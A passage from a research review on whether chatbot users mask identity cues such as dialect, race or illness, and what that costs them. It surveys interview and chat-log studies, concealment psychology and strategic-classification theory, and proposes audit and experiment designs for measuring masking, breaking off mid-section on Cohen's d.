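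For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, Grammarly, ChatGPT and similar tools. Each participant also spent a few minutes typing gossip as if to a best friend, and the researchers had ChatGPT continue it in the same voice. They had asked participants to write naturally and leave mistakes uncorrected, so the exercise can't show how participants normally write to a chatbot.

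Many complaints were about tools that didn't recognise African American English (AAE) or Black names. Autocorrect changed slang in messages to friends, and spellcheckers put red lines under correctly spelled names. One participant concluded that the technology "wasn't built for us". Participants kept using AAE and generally blamed the software. But one woman said the red lines made her self-conscious about using a word, and another said that constant correction makes Black people feel they don't speak properly.

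One graduate student came closer to masking. She said she avoided using AI for anything explicitly related to her race. For example, she would not ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan on Black history because she expected it to leave out the consequences of the events, as textbooks often do. Avoiding such topics gives a chatbot fewer cues to her race, but she didn't say that she expected worse answers because she is Black.

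The same student described a colleague who texts in AAE but was uncomfortable writing to ChatGPT that way because it didn't always recognise what they wrote. If the colleague switches to standard English for that reason, it is the same kind of repair that many Black users of voice assistants reported. But it is unclear from this second-hand account whether the colleague switched or just used ChatGPT less.

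Some participants used AI to change how they came across to other people. One woman said that people use Grammarly to sound more intelligent, and that the result sounds "like a Caucasian person". Another thought a text generator could help applicants write emails that get past an employer's automated screening. These applicants would use one AI system to hide their identity from another, and might be open with the first. Someone who asks a chatbot to "make this sound less Black" tells the chatbot their identity to hide it from someone else.

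### Noticing bias in a story

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, nine of them non-binary or transgender. The discussions drew on prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person buying a car", in which the researchers replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". The stories about non-binary people often centred on the characters' identity. Misgendering came up as a challenge 13 times in 40 stories, and some characters had to decide whether to tell others they were non-binary.

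Non-binary and transgender participants found some of the responses condescending and stereotyped, while men had fewer concerns. But the study also found relatively high trust in ChatGPT's performance among the non-binary participants. People who notice a stereotype may still expect competent help, which would give them less reason to hide their identity. However, the gender in these prompts belonged to a character, so the exercise didn't test how the participants present themselves.

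### What chat logs can and can't reveal

Chat logs record what people typed, while interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used chat logs to compare customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness, clarity and emotion didn't differ significantly.

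If everyone tidied up their English for chatbots, grammar scores should have been higher with chatbots, not lower. But one group can tidy up its English without raising the average. Suppose that 10% of customers speak a dialect and raise their grammar score by 0.5 points when they write to a chatbot, while everyone else gets careless and drops by 0.2. The average falls by 0.13 points, even though every dialect speaker has switched to standard English.

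The study has no data on customers' race or dialect, and a "grammar" rating can't distinguish dialect from haste. A model that treats AAE as incorrect might give a low score both to someone writing in AAE and to someone typing "paris next month. flights hotels?", the researchers' example of a terse message.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at something else, which is how far people pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. The data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users of ChatGPT agreed to share. For a feature t, such as a negation or an article, the measure is

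Conv(B → A, t) = P(B uses t | A has just used t) − P(B uses t)

where A writes a message, B replies, and P is a probability. Suppose a user's replies contain a negation 30% of the time overall, but 38% of the time when ChatGPT's last message contained one. The score is 0.08. A score of zero means that the user's choice doesn't depend on what ChatGPT wrote, and a negative score means that the user moves away from it.

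Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people to compare average scores for function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) with those for 100 common nouns.

| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help, to their helpers | 0.022 | 0.104 |
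| Helpers, to the people asking | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to its users far more, and it adapted more than they did in all eight languages studied. The study covered GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so users of newer chatbots may behave differently.

This is compatible with Zhang and Yu. A customer can write more bluntly to a chatbot than to a person from the first message and still adopt the chatbot's words from one message to the next.

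The formula can't detect dialect masking, even if researchers applied it to features of AAE. For example, a speaker of AAE who normally leaves out some uses of "is" might include them all when writing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers are mostly long and in standard English, so nearly all of them contain "is". The probability that the user writes "is" after such an answer is then almost the same as the user's overall probability, and the score is close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the same person wrote in AAE throughout. The formula only measures changes that follow the chatbot's replies, and masking probably begins before the first reply, so the scores could look the same whether WildChat users mask in every message or never do.

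### Leaving things out for privacy

Users who seem to be masking their identity may be leaving out details because they are concerned about privacy. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT. The students summarised emails, searched contracts and did similar tasks with documents containing names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. The researchers asked them to think aloud, but didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

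In the first session, only one of the ten students deliberately withheld anything, for example by leaving out the "from" and "to" lines of emails. Eight pasted in most of the material, apparently without thinking about it, and the other hardly used the chatbot. For the second session, the researchers added a panel that stopped each message containing certain personal details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them less specific. Eight students then anonymised at least some of the details.

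The participants gave several reasons for removing or keeping details, including whether the task required them, how sensitive they were, whose they were and how much effort it took to remove them. Fair treatment was not one of the reasons. This isn't surprising, since the documents were invented and a social security number gives a chatbot little reason to treat anyone worse. But in a chat log, some of the omissions would look like attempts to hide identity. One student, for example, copied an insurance document starting just below the name at the top.

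Another student stopped anonymising details once he had opted out of having his chats used for training and turned off the chatbot's memory, because he trusted the company to keep its promise. This fits a concern about privacy rather than fair answers.

The change between sessions also suggests that people may give little thought to personal details while they are busy with a task. Before the panel appeared, the students rarely considered what they were revealing. The first session had only ten participants and lasted only an hour, but if other users are similar, many identity cues reach a chatbot because people don't think about them.

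### How many people reported masking?

None of the people described above reported masking a cue to their own identity in a message to a chatbot, which would be a clear case. The autistic man who wouldn't disclose had the relevant motive but was discussing a hypothetical choice. The student who kept AI away from matters of race described something she does, but for a different reason. The speaker who puts on a "white voice" reported a habit with Siri rather than a chatbot.

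Some users may mask even though these studies found no cases. The interviews with autistic people and with Black users, the LGBTQ+ survey and the privacy study had 107 participants in total. If 107 randomly chosen users had all answered no to a direct question about masking, the true share who mask would probably be below 3%. But these participants were volunteers, many were not LGBTQ+, autistic or Black, and the studies were about other topics. Someone who has avoided mentioning their religion to strangers for years might do the same with a chatbot and never think to tell a researcher.

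## What does hiding cost, and who pays?

Nobody has counted the chatbot users who hide their identity, so nobody has measured what they lose by doing it. They may spend time rewriting, leave out context that would have improved the answer, feel the strain of keeping something back, or stop using the chatbot altogether. Someone who hides their dialect probably loses mostly time, while someone who hides an illness may get worse advice.

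### Time, lost context and giving up

Deleting "I'm Muslim" takes a second or two. Rewriting a message in another variety of English takes longer, and the user has to do it for every message. For illustration, 20 seconds a message at ten messages a day would add up to about 20 hours a year. People who grew up with both varieties may need almost no extra time, while others may need minutes and still be unsure of the result.

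*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Cunningham and colleagues on the "invisible labor" that speakers of African American English (AAE) do so that language technology will understand them. Having to adapt their speech in advance leaves them frustrated and alienated. A company that studies its chat logs won't see this labor, because the logs contain only the finished message.

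Lost context is harder for the user to notice. In the audit of questions about eating and weight, users who left out their eating disorder got less safe advice, and they could not have known this from the reply. Dialect can carry useful information too. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a shopping agent for red pants in a medium. A British shopper wants underwear, but an agent that assumes American English would buy trousers. Suppose the shopper hides her dialect by writing "color" and "sneakers" but doesn't think to change "pants". The agent then has more reason to assume American English, and so to buy the wrong item, than if she had changed nothing.

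However, models often miss such cues. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English. Even the best models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, identified the variety only about 70% of the time, and no model averaged 40% for Canadian English. Users therefore remove some information that the model would not have used.

Users who give up on a chatbot, as some speakers do with speech recognition, lose all the help it could have given them. A survey of the remaining users won't measure that loss.

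### The strain of keeping a secret

Psychologists have studied the strain of concealment for decades, but none of the research described here measured it in people using chatbots. In a 2007 review of the field, Pachankis argued that hiding a stigma brings its own stress, because social situations are ambiguous and discovery is always a threat. This contradicts the common assumption that people with a hidden stigma escape the difficulties of people with a visible one.

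*Covering Up What Can't Be Seen* (Smart and Wegner, 1999) proposes that people who keep a secret try not to think about it, which makes the thought return, so they try harder to suppress it. To test this, the researchers recruited 29 female students who reported signs of an eating disorder and 32 who reported none. They randomly assigned each woman to play someone with or without an eating disorder in an interview. The questions began with college life and moved on to meals, weight and self-control. The women who had signs of a disorder and played someone without one were hiding a real stigma.

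Afterwards the women truthfully reported what had been on their minds, and four judges who didn't know the assignments rated recordings of the interviews.

| Average score | Hid a disorder | Had a disorder and played someone with one | Had no disorder and played someone without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed thoughts of eating or body image away (1 to 7) | 5.71 | 3.53 | 2.62 |
| Intrusive share of such thoughts | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
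| Sounded uncomfortable, according to judges (1 to 7) | 2.32 | 3.90 | 3.42 |

The intrusive share comes from two ratings:

intrusive share = P / (P + T)

where P is how often the thoughts "popped" into mind and T is how often the woman tried to think them. A woman who answered 5 and 3 would score 0.63, so the difference between the groups is modest. A second experiment, with 74 women, didn't rely on their descriptions of their own thoughts. During the interview they had to add a first letter to fragments such as "_ATTY". As the interview went on, the women who were hiding a disorder came up with words like "fatty" more readily.

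Contrary to what Smart and Wegner had expected, the judges thought women who were hiding a disorder sounded more at ease than women with nothing to hide. By contrast, Newheiser and Barreto found in the three experiments of *Hidden Costs of Hiding Stigma* that hiding a stigmatised identity could lower people's sense of belonging and even lead others to reject them. Concealment may therefore strain a person whether or not it damages the conversation.

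The mechanism is also in doubt, because hiding a secret need not become an obsession if people can learn to put it out of mind. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review from December 2025, describes experiments in which suppression worked. In one, people who suppressed imagined scenes of events they feared remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them. In another, people who suppressed memories of their own immoral behaviour had fewer intrusive thoughts about it.

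Concealment lasts longest at work. Newheiser, Barreto and Tiemersma ran two studies, one with 95 lesbian, gay and bisexual people and one with 303 people who had a hidden stigma, such as a history of mental illness or poverty. They randomly assigned participants to recall or imagine either hiding or revealing their sexual orientation or stigma at work. Those assigned to hiding reported less belonging, job satisfaction and commitment. But people asked to recall hiding probably think of a workplace where hiding seemed necessary, so a hostile workplace could explain part of the difference among participants who recalled an experience rather than imagined one.

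A typed chat requires none of the sustained effort that racial code-switching at work and autistic camouflaging can demand. *Est-ce que vous compute?* (Falbo and LaCroix, 2021), which cites McCluney and colleagues on the subject, uses "cultural code-switching" for changes in behaviour, manner of speaking and appearance. Members of minorities may do it to gain acceptance, avoid hostility or get ahead. An employee who does it at work has to keep it up all day, among people who affect her career. Camouflaging is similarly demanding for autistic people, who may force themselves to make eye contact or hold back repetitive movements.

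The strain is probably much smaller for most chatbot users than in these studies. Smart and Wegner's interviewer kept returning to the secret, whereas a user can delete a sentence and move on. The closest parallel to that interview is a long conversation about something personal. A man who calls his husband "my partner" while asking for marriage advice has to avoid "he" in every later message too. If the chatbot has a memory, he may also wonder whether it has already inferred what he is hiding.

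### Why the same bar costs some people more

Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies people who change the information a decision system has about them to get a better result. For example, people who would repay a loan anyway open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores. Researchers can use the theory to compare the burden such changes place on different groups.

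Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, consider a system that accepts or rejects people by a published rule f. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and does so only if acceptance is worth the cost. The social burden of the rule is

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

where y = 1 marks the people who deserve acceptance, the minimum is the cheapest change that would get a person accepted, and E is the average over all such people. Anyone the system would accept unchanged counts as zero. People who find the change too expensive and give up still count at full cost, so the burden doesn't shrink when they leave.

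The same change can cost one group more than another. Suppose every change costs members of group b κ times as much as members of group a, with κ greater than 1. If the deserving members of both groups start with the same features, the difference in burden, which Milli and colleagues call the social gap, is

B_b − B_a = (κ − 1) × B_a

In a hypothetical example, an employer's software scores cover letters from 0 to 100 for careful writing. An applicant is qualified if their letter would score at least 50 without polishing. An interview is worth ten hours of work to every applicant. Adding a point takes native speakers half an hour and second-language speakers an hour, so κ is 2. Native speakers will therefore add up to 20 points and second-language speakers up to 10. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65.

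| Score before polishing | Native speaker's cost of reaching 65 | Second-language speaker's cost of reaching 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (unqualified) | 8.5 hours | 17 hours, so gives up |
| 50 (qualified) | 7.5 hours | 15 hours, so gives up |
| 60 (qualified) | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 70 (qualified) | None | None |

If each group has one applicant in each row, the social burden is (7.5 + 2.5 + 0) / 3, or 3.3 hours, for native speakers and 6.7 hours for second-language speakers. The gap is 3.3 hours, which matches the formula.

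The employer also makes two mistakes, interviewing the unqualified native speaker and missing a qualified second-language speaker. Moving the bar only trades one kind of mistake for the other. A bar of 70 would sort native speakers perfectly but exclude second-language speakers who start between 50 and 60. A bar of 60 would sort second-language speakers perfectly but admit native speakers who start as low as 40.

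Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove a general version of this pattern in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. In their model, if one group's costs are higher and the system must apply the same rule to everyone, the best rule errs only by admitting unqualified people from the low-cost group and excluding qualified people from the high-cost group, unless a single rule happens to fit everyone. Costs can include money, time, effort and how much a given expense burdens someone.

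Helping the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose free software halves the time second-language speakers need to gain each point. The employer can now sort both groups perfectly with a bar of 70, so a native speaker who starts at 60 needs five hours to pass instead of two and a half. Hu and colleagues found cases in which such a subsidy left both groups worse off and benefited only the decision-maker.

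A higher bar also widens the gap between the groups' burdens. In the example, raising it from 65 to 70 without a subsidy would increase the burdens to 5 and 10 hours. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap widens when one group needs more effort to raise its scores. They prove the same, under some further conditions, when deserving members of one group start with lower scores. They found such a difference in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Second-language applicants may have both disadvantages, since their grammatical errors can come from writing in a second language rather than from carelessness.

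A fairness test could miss the problem. One in three qualified applicants from each group clears the bar of 65 before anyone polishes a letter, so a comparison of those rates would find no bias. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal acceptance rates among qualified people do not guarantee a small gap in burden. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Hu and colleagues with showing that unequal costs can produce unequal results even when the decision rule ignores group membership.

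This theory only partly fits chatbots. Someone who asks how to remove a stain isn't competing for a place, and a chatbot usually has no unqualified users to keep out, so Hu's pattern of errors matters mainly when an AI system selects people. Social burden still applies, because almost everyone with an ordinary question deserves a good answer. If one group has to rewrite its questions to get the good answers another group gets by typing naturally, the group that rewrites bears the whole burden.

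The theory also assumes that people know the rule and never put effort into a change that doesn't help. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to learn the rule over time, as self-published romance authors did by trading tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Chatbot users rarely get such clear results to learn from. A user who expects prejudice where there is none can spend 20 hours a year rewriting messages for no benefit.

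### A burden or an ordinary choice?

Many people may not mind writing to a machine in a standard language. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. The most popular idea was virtual assistants that understand dialect, which 71% favoured, but only 52% saw a use for chatbots that understand it and 34% for chatbots that answer in it. Just over half thought their dialect was suited only to speech, although two-thirds wrote it at least occasionally. Some said Standard German was easier to write.

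Dialect has high prestige in Switzerland, yet people there often reserve Standard German for writing. A Swiss user who types a question in Standard German is following an ordinary convention, not hiding a low-status dialect. That convention doesn't apply to speech, and 87% of the Swiss respondents wanted assistants that understand spoken or written dialect.

The survey used a convenience sample, recruited partly through dialect societies, and 115 respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving them out hardly changed which technologies were most popular. But the researchers asked whether each tool would be useful, so some respondents may have been thinking of other speakers' needs.

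Speakers of non-American varieties of English also seem to want only a little dialect from a chatbot. Oh and colleagues had native speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English compare pairs of replies. One reply in each pair used only the dialect features that native linguists thought suitable for a model, and the other used those typical of people. Raters preferred the lighter version in about 81% of pairs and the fuller one in about 4%. They objected to features such as "youse" and the filler word "like", which they might use themselves but didn't want from an assistant. Neither reply was in standard American English, so the comparison doesn't show whether raters would have preferred that.

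Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want an AI system to use in seven situations, including professional help, customer service and text messages. Most preferred either standard English or an option to switch between standard English and African American English (AAE). They leaned toward standard English in formal settings, especially for email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. For text messages, they were also more willing to let the system detect which variety to use. Most participants had attended college, so people with less schooling might answer differently.

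Fear that models will imitate AAE badly may explain some of this reluctance, but probably not all of it. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans rated AAE text from three models. On average, they found it at least as authentic as transcribed speech and mostly inoffensive, though they slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of tweets sounded mocking.

These results mostly concern how a machine should write, and a user can want replies in standard English without wanting to write that way. In the German survey, more people wanted technology that understands dialect than technology that produces it. A chatbot that understands AAE and answers in standard English would suit such users, who would not have to rewrite their messages.

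People's preferences may also be a response to discrimination. Sandoval and colleagues point out that Black Americans have had good reason to be cautious with AAE outside their private lives, because schools and employers have penalised it. The survey can't show whether someone who prefers standard English for a work email likes it better or has learned that people are penalised for not using it.

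The main argument against treating the switch as an ordinary choice is that a choice between two ways of writing is free only if both get equally good service. Amazon's shopping assistant failed on most questions that left out "is", as AAE often does, so speakers who left it out usually had to add the verb to get an answer that others got without effort. Falbo and LaCroix say the pressure to code-switch is often a double bind, in which every option carries a penalty. A speaker who writes naturally risks a worse answer, and avoiding that risk means suppressing part of how she speaks. They call it "cultural smothering" when people change aspects of their cultural identity because the setting is unwelcoming.

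But hiding can still take little effort when it isn't a free choice. A lawyer who switches between AAE and standard English all day can easily add "is" to a question about a jacket, even if it's unfair that she has to. Rewriting is much harder for someone who writes standard English slowly or doesn't know which words caused the failure. The burden is therefore likely to be heaviest for people with the least schooling in standard English. A company can spare all of these users the work by improving the model once, whereas users who rewrite have to do it again with every message.

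If models served everyone equally, users would no longer need to rewrite their messages, though they might still do it out of habit. Falbo and LaCroix offer no technical solution and expect these problems to persist until society becomes less unequal.

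## How should an evaluation capture masking?

An evaluation of masking has to measure both how a model responds to an identity cue and how many people remove the cue before sending a message. Counterfactual audits measure the model's response as if nobody masked. Usage logs contain only the messages people sent, so they omit the cues some users edited out and the messages others would have sent had they not stopped using the chatbot. The design proposed below combines an audit with experiments on users and a panel that tracks people who leave. Researchers have tried versions of most of these parts separately, but nobody appears to have combined them to study masking with chatbots.

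### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's replies average 90 out of 100 when questions are in standard English and 80 when the same questions are in a dialect. Of 100 people who speak the dialect, 60 rewrite their questions in standard English and get replies that also average 90. For them, the effort of rewriting is as bad as losing 3 points.

| Method | Calculation | Gap |
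|---|---|---|
| Audit of the same question in both varieties | 90 − 80 | 10 |
| Logs, sorted by the user's group | 90 − (60 × 90 + 40 × 80) / 100 | 4 |
| Logs by group, plus the cost of rewriting | 4 + (60 × 3) / 100 | 5.8 |
| Logs, sorted by the dialect of the message | 90 − 80 | 10 |

The audit measures the model's bias correctly, but it can't show that most of the group avoid that bias by rewriting their questions, or how much of a burden this is for them. Comparing user groups makes the chatbot look fairer than it is, because these rewrites narrow the gap between the groups. If all 100 rewrote their questions, the gap would fall to zero, but the model would be just as biased.

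Sorting the messages by dialect recovers the full 10 points. But it treats the 60 people who rewrote their messages as standard English users, so it misses 60 of the 100 people the bias affects.

People who leave distort the logs further. If 20 of the 40 who write in dialect stop using the chatbot, the average for the remaining 80 rises to 87.5, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 4 points to 2.5. If the graduate student's colleague in the study by Basoah and colleagues stopped using ChatGPT because it didn't always recognise African American English (AAE), the logs would not record the reason.

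Analysts can rarely compare user groups in public logs. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that WildChat, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, has no demographic data and over-represents heavy users. Analysts would have to detect dialect instead, which is harder than the example assumes.

A short message without dialect features is weak evidence that its writer has masked anything. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of the dialect. They used only interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well, because people may speak more formally to strangers. A linguist checked each excerpt for five grammatical features, such as a missing "is", and found none in 37 excerpts.

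The best detector in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, found 98% of the excerpts that contained a given dialect feature, and 85% of its detections were correct. With reasoning off, only 57% were correct. In ordinary chat logs, a larger share of detections would probably be false because dialect is much rarer there. Suppose 1 message in 100 contains a feature, and a detector finds all of these but also wrongly flags 4% of the other messages. About four in five flagged messages would then be false alarms.

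### Five measures

Let S be the average score of replies to comparable users who never had the cue, U the average score when members of the group leave the cue in, and M the average score when they mask it. Let r be the masking rate and c the burden of masking on a user, measured in the same points as the scores.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked gap | S − U | 10 |
| Masking rate | r | 60% |
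| Benefit of masking | M − U | 10 |
| Remaining gap | S − [rM + (1 − r)U] | 4 |
| Cost | r × c | 1.8 |

The remaining gap and the cost add up to the 5.8 points that the group loses on average. The first four measures are linked:

remaining gap = unmasked gap − r × benefit

A remaining gap of 4 points could therefore also come from a chatbot that has a bias of only 4 points and whose users never mask. The logs of the two chatbots would show the same gap, though only one leads people to rewrite their questions.

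Masking may work less well than in the example. If it raised the score only from 80 to 84, the remaining gap would be 7.6 points and the total loss 9.4, almost as much as if nobody had masked. Masking can even make answers worse, as it did when leaving out an eating disorder led to less safe advice. People may also mask mainly on topics where they expect the worst bias, so researchers should measure the benefit of masking on questions that people masked.

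The burden of masking should include time and strain but not lost context, which already lowers M. Researchers could estimate this burden by offering people a better reply if they rewrite their question. If half accept for a gain of 3 points, and fewer accept for a smaller gain, the typical burden is 3 points. Social burden in strategic classification is a similar measure, but it counts only the effort needed to be accepted by a classifier.

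### Four versions of each request

The audit would send each request in four versions, with the identity cue stated, implied, masked or absent. In a question about planning a working day, a Muslim user could write "I'm Muslim" (stated) or open with "salaam" and mention prayer times (implied). For the masked version, the same user would rewrite the message to hide their religion. The absent version would come from someone who had no such cue to hide. The masked and absent versions may look alike, but the masked one can contain leftover cues or lack a detail needed for a good answer.

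Tonneau and colleagues ran the closest existing audit. It compared prompts that revealed identity through a direct statement, a name, dialect or earlier conversations with prompts that had no cue, but it didn't include a masked version. They measured whether different cues to the same group changed the answers in the same way across prompts. For Black users, the changes from names and from stated identity had a correlation of about 0.84, but dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. An audit that tests one cue can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for people who reveal the same identity in another way.

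In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models, collecting more than 10 million responses. Explicit statements of identity produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues. Real users probably rarely open with "I am female", so an audit that relies on such statements may overstate the bias users encounter. An audit could correct for this by weighting each cue by how often it occurs in real chats.

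The résumé-whitening study had a masked version, and researchers have used software to delete identity phrases from prompts. But people should write the masked versions for a chatbot audit, because software may change the wrong things. Zhang and Yu had a language model rewrite customers' chatbot messages in the style people use with human agents. A system trained on messages to human agents then recognised what customers wanted less often, a relative drop of 1.9%.

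### Writing to a friend, an expert and a chatbot

Researchers could test for masking by asking the same participants to write similar requests to a friend, a human expert and a chatbot, in random order, and counting the identity cues in each. Suppose speakers of African American English use 6 dialect features per 100 words with a friend, 3 with an expert and 1 with a chatbot. The drop from 6 to 3 may just reflect formality. But formality doesn't explain the drop from 3 to 1 well, because customers in Zhang and Yu's study wrote less formally to chatbots than to human agents.

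People might still write differently to a chatbot than to an expert because they want to be understood, rather than to hide their identity. Comparing the two would also miss people who hide as much from the expert as from the chatbot. For cues such as personal details, a second group of participants who don't expect prejudice would show how much people normally leave out when they write to a chatbot.

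The expert needs to be a real person. In the *LLMs as Oracles* experiment, a language model played the human expert, so participants may have been reacting to its style rather than to their beliefs about people and AI. Analysing only the first message would also avoid this problem, because participants write it before they get a reply.

Goergen and colleagues used a similar design but measured how analytical people said they were, not whether they hid their identity. They randomly assigned 1,485 people to describe themselves to an AI, to a human or with no assessor. At least four days later, 1,138 of them returned and described themselves again to an AI or a human. Those who switched between an AI and a human changed their self-description more than those who had the same kind of assessor twice. Testing the same people twice makes it less likely that the difference comes from who happened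 to be in each group.

### Changing what users believe

If people mask because they expect unfairness, evidence of fairness should make them mask less. Kang's laboratory experiment tested this with employers' diversity statements. Goergen and colleagues changed beliefs about AI by asking some participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition. These participants then ranked their analytical traits even lower than participants who expected a human assessor did.

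For chatbots, the proposal is to give randomly chosen groups different information and see who stops hiding the cue.

| What participants learn | Who should mask or edit less |
|---|---|
| The chatbot answers every group equally well | People who want fair treatment |
| The chatbot understands their dialect | People who want to be understood |
| The company will not keep the conversation | People who want privacy |

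People who keep editing their writing regardless of what they are told about the chatbot may be doing so out of habit. The messages about fairness and understanding overlap, because a chatbot that answers everyone equally well presumably also understands them. Researchers could separate the two by first telling everyone that the chatbot understands their dialect, and then telling half of them that it also treats everyone fairly.

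Researchers have to tell participants the truth about each chatbot's bias. Audits have found bias in some models and not in others, so researchers could let participants use two real chatbots and give them the audit results for each. They would have to hide the brand names, or participants might respond to a company's reputation instead of the audit results.

The number of participants depends on how common masking is. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

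n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the masking rates with and without the information. To detect a fall from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 people per group. A fall from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800. If masking is rare, they would do better to recruit people who already say they do it, though the results would then apply only to such people.

### Counting the people who leave

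A panel would follow people for several weeks, ask them to report their own identity, and record who stops using the chatbot and why. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses data from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The study produced 386 of a possible 440 transcripts (88%), so a panel of this kind is feasible. To track masking, the panel would have to keep paying people to answer surveys after they stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether someone had given up on the chatbot or tired of the study.

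People sometimes stay in a system they can see is unfair. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments, in which 368, 713 and 416 participants played small-business owners applying for loans. Each application cost 50 coins and brought in 100 if an AI approved it. Participants could apply up to ten times, pay to try to raise their credit score, or stop.

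Some participants faced a fair AI, while others faced one that approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other at the same credit score. After each round, participants saw how the AI had treated both groups. The bias did not significantly affect how long they kept applying or whether they tried to improve their scores, even when the groups were men and women. People in the disadvantaged group did rate the biased AI as less fair. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where participants could not improve their scores, bias did affect whether people kept applying.

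A panel should therefore count departures and also ask people how fair they think the chatbot is. Researchers could also adapt the loan experiment to test masking directly. Its participants were able to raise their scores but not hide their group, so the new version could add a button that lets them pay a few coins to hide it.

### Artificial dialect

Many audits use software to write their dialect prompts, which can make a model look more or less biased than it is. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers during preference training. After software translated a standard test into African American English (AAE), the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often. All 17 scored the standard English texts higher than the translations. But when people had written both versions, six models scored the standard English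 higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

The models may have been penalising odd text rather than dialect. In an earlier check, AAE speakers rated the output of one of the translation programs only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts had no question attached, so the models had to score them in an unusual way.

Tests that use artificial dialect can also hide a problem. Lin and colleagues found that models' performance on reasoning problems fell far less when software added AAE features than when AAE speakers rewrote the problems.

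Language models can overuse some features of a dialect and underuse others. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to play African Americans telling their life stories, and compared the results with interviews with real speakers. Gemma 2 27B used "ain't" 254 times per 10,000 sentences, three times as often as the speakers. But it used multiple negation, as in "I don't never have no problems", only 188 times per 10,000 sentences, while the speakers used it 515 times. The models also filled the stories with absent fathers, poverty and gangs. An audit that used such text would test reactions to a stereotyped biography as well as to the dialect, though a model asked only to translate a single question into the dialect would have less room to invent a biography.

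Model-written AAE isn't always a caricature, judging by the ratings that Sandoval and colleagues collected from Black Americans. But the raters thought some of it had more AAE features than the human text, which could mean that the models were exaggerating.

The safest solution is to have speakers of the dialect write the prompts. If that costs too much, they can check a sample of them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes guidelines for annotators, who should watch for dialect features piled up in a way no real speaker would use, and for text that reads like mockery. The guidelines are for judging a model's output, but auditors could use them to screen their own prompts.

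### Biased graders

Audits with thousands of long answers usually need a language model to grade them, and the grader may be biased too. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes studies in which such graders gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Another study found that they may favour wording more familiar to them. A grader with these biases could mark down a good answer because it contains dialect.

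Auditors can test a grader for dialect bias by giving it the same answer twice, once after a question in dialect and once after the same question in standard English. Any consistent difference in the scores comes from the grader. Auditors can remove this bias by always showing the grader the standard version of the question, but the grader then can't judge whether the model misread the user's own words. People from the affected group should therefore grade a sample too.

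### Separately or side by side

In May 2026, Kondapally and colleagues reported that models show more dialect bias when they rate two versions of a tweet side by side than when they rate each one separately. They measured the bias with Cohen's d:

d = average difference in scores / standard deviation of the differences

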